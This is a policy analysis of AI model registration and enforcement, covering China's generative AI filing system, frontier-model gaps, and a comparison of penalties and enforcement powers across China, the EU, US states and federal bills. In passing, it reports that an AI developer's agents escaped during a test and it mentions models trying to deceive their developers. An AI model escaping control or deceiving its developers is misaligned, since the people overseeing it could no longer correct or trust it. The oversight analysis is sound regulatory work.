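By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Beijing had 325 filed services by late October, about a quarter of the national total, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

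These figures are not counts of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* reports that companies had developed 92 of the 201 models then on file in Beijing independently and fine-tuned the other 109 from models already on file. Eighty were for particular industries, including tourism and e-commerce.

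The algorithm register is larger still, with 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. About 87% of the entries concerned generative AI. Guha and colleagues' fear that filings could swamp an agency is realistic here. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions.

The public sees very little of what companies submit. The CAC publishes each algorithm's name, type, owner, product, purpose and filing number in Word documents, with no way to search them. Researchers can use the lists to follow the industry's growth, but not to track a developer's successive models. DeepSeek, for example, had only two entries. The earlier one appeared seven months before the company released the model that made it famous. Companies must report changes to their filings within ten working days, so officials may know about later versions that are not on the public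 list.

### App stores matter more than fines

Under the 2022 rules, a company that refuses to correct a missing filing can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). Shenzhen offers companies subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register, ten times the maximum fine.

The greater threat is losing access to customers. Officials can suspend a service, and some app stores have removed non-compliant apps on official instructions. These stores now ask for a filing number before they list a new app. Apps already online must display the name and number of the filed model they use. This resembles McKernon and colleagues' plan to have business customers check the register, except that a few app stores do much of the checking. The CAC can also cancel a filing obtained with false information, which gives it something close to Hadfield's "off-switch". If a foreign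 service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

There is little public evidence about individual cases. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. It is unclear how many had failed to file and how many had broken other rules. The CAC can therefore act against many products at once, but the figure does not measure how many companies obey the filing rules.

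Officials also have broad powers to investigate. During an inspection, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms, and give technical help. But Pi and colleagues had to rely mainly on public documents, so they could not observe how officials use these powers.

### Why a powerful model may escape

Article 2 of the 2023 rules exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) interprets the scope the same way. The rules also have no training-compute threshold. A company could train a model with ten times the computation that triggers American laws, and it would not have to file the model as a generative AI service if it used it only for its own research or trading. A much smaller company would have to file a chatbot that recommends hotels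 to the public.

This is a serious gap for a frontier register. California's law, by contrast, covers internal use. If a Chinese developer's unreleased agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the company might never have filed the model they ran on. Other laws could still apply to the break-in.

One advantage of the Chinese approach is that the developer of a small but capable model like o1-mini would have to file before offering it to the Chinese public. A company that sells a model only to other businesses may also have to complete an algorithm filing, because the CAC has a filing category for technical support to enterprise customers.

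The CAC's priorities also determine what companies must report after launch. Under the 2023 rules, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, adjust the model and tell the authorities. The rules do not require providers to report the theft of a model's weights or an attempt by a model to deceive its developer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China regulates AI output more completely than any other country in the comparison, but that its rules do not cover agents.

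### What other ministries do

The CAC coordinates the system but shares the work with other agencies. It issued the 2022 rules with the market regulator and the ministries for industry and public security. It issued the 2023 rules with six other central bodies, including the state planning commission and the ministries for education and science, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Each body supervises generative AI within its own field, so the police deal with crimes and the broadcasting regulator deals with film and television.

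The industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, plays a central role in AI standards and safety evaluations, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The CAC can therefore draw on specialists elsewhere in government, though it is unclear how often they help examine a filing.

The Commerce Ministry keeps a separate register of technology exports. In October 2026 DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration there so they could release models openly and license them abroad, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. A week earlier, the commerce and science ministries had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. These controls could apply to a model that the Chinese public never uses, as long as the technology leaves the country, but they would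 not cover a model that stays inside a Chinese company.

### Whether the standards cover loss of control

TC260, a technical standards committee under the CAC, sets the detailed safety tests. Its standard for generative AI services took effect in November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The committee based the standard on a technical document from February 2024. A related draft on training data lists four main kinds of risk: content that violates socialist core values, discrimination, commercial violations and harm to other people's rights. These are natural concerns for a content regulator, but they have little to do with whether a model could escape its developer's control.

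TC260 has since paid more attention to that danger. It set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, and in May more than 350 people from over 200 organisations met to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A TC260 report on agents mostly concerns data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

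In September the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks, and that TC260 had published the third version of its AI safety framework. The Carnegie Endowment said an earlier version might preview future standards and possibly regulations. But there is no clear public evidence that companies must now test for loss of control to complete a filing. TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, and a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China.

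Stricter tests would not by themselves bring internal models into the system. The 2024 draft of the filing standard, in CSET's translation, defines generative AI services as services to the public, and Article 2 of the 2023 rules has the same limit. Officials would have to change that limit or use another law. A comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, and in July 2026 the state planning commission called for faster work on it.

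## How the choice of regulator changes enforcement

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue misses a required filing and stays silent for 90 days. It could owe about $14,000 in China, $90,000 in New York or $1.2 billion in the European Union. A regulator's effectiveness also depends heavily on other factors, including whether anyone would notice the missing filing and whether officials could stop the developer's models.

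### The price of 90 days

The developer is hypothetical. Its models exceed every compute threshold, it sells them in all these places, and it meets each law's revenue and spending tests. In each case, it submits one required filing 90 days late.

| Missed filing | Status | Calculation | Most it could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm filing | In force | One fine of up to 100,000 yuan | About $14,000 |
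| New York, disclosure statement | Law from January 2027 | 90 × $1,000 | $90,000, plus an amount equal to its unpaid assessments |
| FRONTIER Act, disclosure statement | Bill | 90 × $10,000 | $900,000 |
| California, quarterly risk summary | In force | One violation | $1 million |
| New York, quarterly risk summary | Law from January 2027 | One first violation | $1 million |
| Illinois, quarterly risk summary | Law from 2028 | One violation | $3 million |
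| FRONTIER Act, quarterly risk summary | Bill | 90 × $1 million | $90 million |
| Energy Department bill, material for testing | Bill | 90 × at least $1 million | At least $90 million, with no stated maximum |
| Kill Switch Act, incident report | Bill | 90 × $2 million | $180 million |
| European Union, notice of a powerful model | In force | 3% × $40 billion | $1.2 billion |

The developer earns about $110 million a day, so it would earn New York's $90,000 in 71 seconds, California's $1 million in 13 minutes and the EU's $1.2 billion in 11 days.

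The table compares different duties. New York's disclosure statement names a company's owners and contacts, while the Kill Switch Act's report concerns a system that may be out of control. The quarterly risk summary allows a fairer comparison, because California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all require nearly the same document. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for it is 90 times the two states' maximum for a first violation, and the whole difference comes from one sentence that counts each day as a separate violation.

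The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act sets two conflicting penalties for failing to register. An unregistered developer faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, but the bill also sets a $1 million daily penalty for any violation of the same section, which includes the duty to register. For 90 days without registration, the government could therefore ask for $90 million instead of $900,000. A court would probably apply the lower penalty because it is specific to registration, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions only the higher one.

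Most of these figures are maximums, so a developer might pay less. Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the Attorney General's penalties depend on how severe the violation was. The EU can fine only intentional or negligent conduct. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consider the company's culpability, record and good faith, and whether it reported the violation itself. The bill would also excuse a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A developer that learned on day 70 that a software fault had blocked its report, and sent the report on day 90, might owe nothing.

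By contrast, the Energy Department bill sets a fine of "not less than" $1 million a day, according to the copy on Congress.wiki, so nobody could reduce it below that amount for an honest mistake.

Three of the schemes may never become law. Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January, but in late November the bill was still in committee, Broadband Breakfast reported.

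Daily fines also take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones, unlike fines set as a percentage of revenue. For a developer with $1 billion in revenue, the EU's 3% would come to $30 million. The Kill Switch Act's maximum would still be $180 million, or 18% of revenue, compared with less than 0.5% for the company with $40 billion in revenue. But a daily fine gives a late company a reason to file today instead of next month, which California's single $1 million maximum does not do once the deadline has passed.

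AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If the law mostly requires companies to submit documents, a company that doesn't submit them escapes most of the law. A missing filing is therefore a serious breach, and a $90,000 penalty for it is very low.

### Who would notice

How easily anyone notices a missing filing depends mainly on what kind of filing it is.

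A missing registration is the easiest violation to spot, because New York will publish a list of the developers that have filed, and the FRONTIER Act would create a similar list. In China, an app store may notice first, when it asks a company for a filing number and the company has none.

Only an office that expects a quarterly summary will notice if it is missing. California's emergency agency could track deadlines for the developers it knows about, but the state has no register for identifying the others. A company whose revenue had just passed $500 million might go unnoticed for a long time, unlike one with $40 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could also opt in to receive the summaries, so the federal office would not be the only one able to notice a late summary.

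Officials may not know that an incident report is missing if they have never heard of the incident. The Kill Switch Act's daily fine for failing to file such a report is the largest in the table, but Homeland Security might never learn that it could collect $180 million unless an employee, a victim or another investigation revealed the incident.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to open their records to a private verifier, which could help enforcement by describing unreported incidents in its assessment. However, the bill's clause on referring violations to the Attorney General covers only breaches of the verification rules, so it does not clearly require the verifier to refer a developer's failure to report an incident.

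### Whether the recipient can get evidence and punish

Once an official notices the gap, the next steps depend on how the law divides the work.

| Regime | Who can demand documents | Who decides the fine |
|---|---|---|
| California | The Attorney General | A court |
| New York, disclosure statement | The Attorney General; the financial regulator's power is uncertain | The financial regulator, after a hearing |
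| New York, risk summary | The Attorney General; the financial regulator's power is uncertain | A court |
| European Union | The Commission | The Commission, subject to the EU's Court of Justice |
| China | The internet regulator and other agencies | The internet regulator |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal or state lawyers, once they sue | A federal court |
| Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, by subpoena | Homeland Security, after a hearing |
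| Energy Department bill | The Energy Department | The penalty clause names nobody |

In the EU, the office that notices a missing document can write to the developer, demand an explanation and prepare a fine. In California, the emergency agency has no duty to tell the Attorney General about a missing document, and it would have to persuade him to take the case. With at most $1 million at stake, he might reasonably decide that a late form deserves less of his lawyers' time than a fraud or an oil spill, and decline.

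A single body can act faster, but it also judges its own complaints. If the Commission asks for the wrong document, it also decides whether the company was right to refuse, at least until the case reaches a court. A separate prosecutor provides an early check on weak cases.

New York combines the two approaches by letting the financial regulator punish a missing registration but not a missing risk summary. This makes sense for fines because the office can prove from its own records that a registration is missing, but it might need the developer's internal documents to prove that a summary it received was inadequate.

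A regulator that can inspect a developer also relies less on the developer's filing. The European Commission can test a model after its developer fails to describe it properly, and the Energy Department could demand the model's weights. Homeland Security could subpoena documents and testimony, and could investigate outside the United States where the law allowed. But the Kill Switch Act mentions on-site inspection only for verifying that a company has obeyed an emergency order, so before an order, officials would have to rely on documents and interviews.

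The FRONTIER Act gives its Under Secretary no subpoena power, so the office would rely mainly on verifiers' reports. If a state attorney general thought the public version of a report hid too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redactions. The reports and reviews help with a developer that hires a verifier and cooperates with it, but a developer that refused would have to be sued.

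### Stopping a model

For a developer of this size, losing its customers is a much greater threat than most of the fines. If an official order took all its models offline and stopped all its revenue, it would lose as much in 11 days as the EU's maximum fine. Anthropic's two newest models were unavailable for 18 days in June 2026. A complete stop of that length would cost the invented developer nearly $2 billion in sales.

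The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and Chinese officials can suspend a service. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order covering a model, altered copies of it, and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by releasing a slightly different version. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, so the Secretary would not have to rely entirely on the developer's own reports.

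But a late form alone would rarely meet the conditions for an American or European order, so even a powerful regulator may only be able to send letters and impose fines.

Registration could be an exception. The FRONTIER Act forbids large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and lets the US Attorney General ask a court for an injunction to enforce this rule. A judge could therefore order a company to stop operating its models until it registered, which is a much stronger threat than a penalty of $10,000 a day. The statement is so short that the company could comply within a day.

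New York's law contains the same prohibition, but its registration section, as published by the New York State Senate, provides only for civil penalties, fees and costs. The state's Attorney General has an older power to ask courts to stop repeated illegality in business. She might use it against a developer that stayed unregistered, but she would have to show that it applied.

### Federal fines after *SEC v. Jarkesy*

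The Constitution also affects which American agencies can collect a fine. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that English common-law courts heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a hedge-fund manager was entitled to a jury after the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined him for fraud following a hearing before its own judge.

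The remedy mattered most. A civil penalty is meant to punish, and courts with juries traditionally handled punitive fines. The claim also closely resembled ordinary fraud, which people have long been able to sue over. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that the Court left an exception for "public rights", which include tax collection, immigration and patents, but has never fully defined it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

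For a frontier register, the ruling probably makes false filings harder to punish in an agency's own proceedings than missing ones. Lying to the government about a test is close to fraud. A developer that files nothing has breached a duty that exists only by statute, and the Court has sometimes let agencies punish breaches of that kind, such as unsafe workplaces, without a jury. The government would therefore have a better argument in the 90-day case, but it could still lose because the fine would be a punishment.

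The US Supreme Court explained one lawful enforcement design on 4 June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*, one of two rulings that day in favour of federal regulators (JURIST, *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings*, 2026). The Federal Communications Commission had fined AT&T $57 million and Verizon $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued that the agency had denied them a jury.

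The companies challenging their FCC fines lost eight to one because they had never been obliged to pay. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the justices treated the fine orders as statements of the agency's views. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury can hear the whole case afresh. Until then the company owes no interest, and the agency cannot hold the unpaid fine against it. All nine justices supported this rule, but Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought the companies should get their money back.

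This helps an agency that wants to investigate and announce a penalty more than one that wants to collect it. A developer that failed to make a required filing for 90 days could leave the fine unpaid for up to five years without owing interest. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, though the cost of a trial and the damage to their reputation will deter some of them. The Justice Department may also decide that other cases deserve priority.

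The FRONTIER Act avoids the constitutional problem by sending every civil penalty to court from the start. The Kill Switch Act is more open to challenge, because Homeland Security could "assess" the bill's $180 million penalty after its own hearing, and the bill doesn't say that a company may refuse to pay until a jury has heard the case. Congress could copy the Federal Communications Commission's procedure. It could also let the company choose between a hearing and a court, or let the agency's own lawyers sue so that the agency wouldn't have to wait for the Justice Department.

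The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, so it does not prevent New York's financial regulator from holding its hearing. New York's own constitution governs the right to a jury there. The amendment is also less of an obstacle to federal orders to stop a model, since courts traditionally issued injunctions without juries. As far as the jury requirement is concerned, a federal agency could therefore find it easier to shut down a product worth billions than to collect a much smaller fine. It would still need statutory authority and a fair procedure.

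### Agencies with other work to do

A regulator can have all the powers in these tables and not use them, especially if its officials care more about another part of their job, such as fighting wildfires or supervising banks.

Legal scholar Eric Biber argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that an agency with several goals tends to neglect those that conflict with its main goal and are hard to measure. He drew on American agencies that manage public land and the environment. A forestry agency, for example, can count the timber it sells more easily than it can measure the health of a forest. One possible remedy is to have a second agency, with different priorities, watch the first. Biber relied on theory and case studies, which are better suited to explaining how neglect happens than to measuring how often it does.

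In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan compared performance ratings of federal agencies and found that those combining regulation with other work did worse on average than more specialised ones. He also studied the Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore drilling sites, collected the government's royalties and policed safety before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Carrigan thought it was too simple to blame the disaster on the agency caring more about revenue than safety, as many people did, because separate parts of the agency handled royalties and offshore safety, and politicians had long wanted more drilling. Separating an agency's functions can also make them harder to coordinate.

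His averages aren't enough to decide where to put a frontier register. Legislators may give the hardest jobs to agencies that already do several things, which would make those agencies look worse than they are. The agencies he compared also ran much larger programmes. A frontier register would have perhaps a dozen filers, so one official could check in a morning who had filed, even in an agency with thousands of employees.

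Biber's point about measurement applies better here. An office can easily count late filings, so it will probably pursue the hypothetical developer once it notices the missing filing, but it will have more trouble judging whether a risk summary left out the test that mattered. A busy agency could therefore collect every document on time, report perfect compliance to the legislature, and learn very little about the models.

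The small number of filers also makes each case more political. Fining one of 3,000 stockbrokers hardly affects an agency's other work. If the Commission fined one of a dozen AI developers $1.2 billion, US officials might raise the fine with its trade negotiators the same day. The Commerce Department would have a similar conflict if it wanted to punish a company whose exports it was promoting. Carrigan's account of offshore drilling suggests that moving the register to a separate office would be of limited help if the elected officials overseeing both offices wanted the company left alone.
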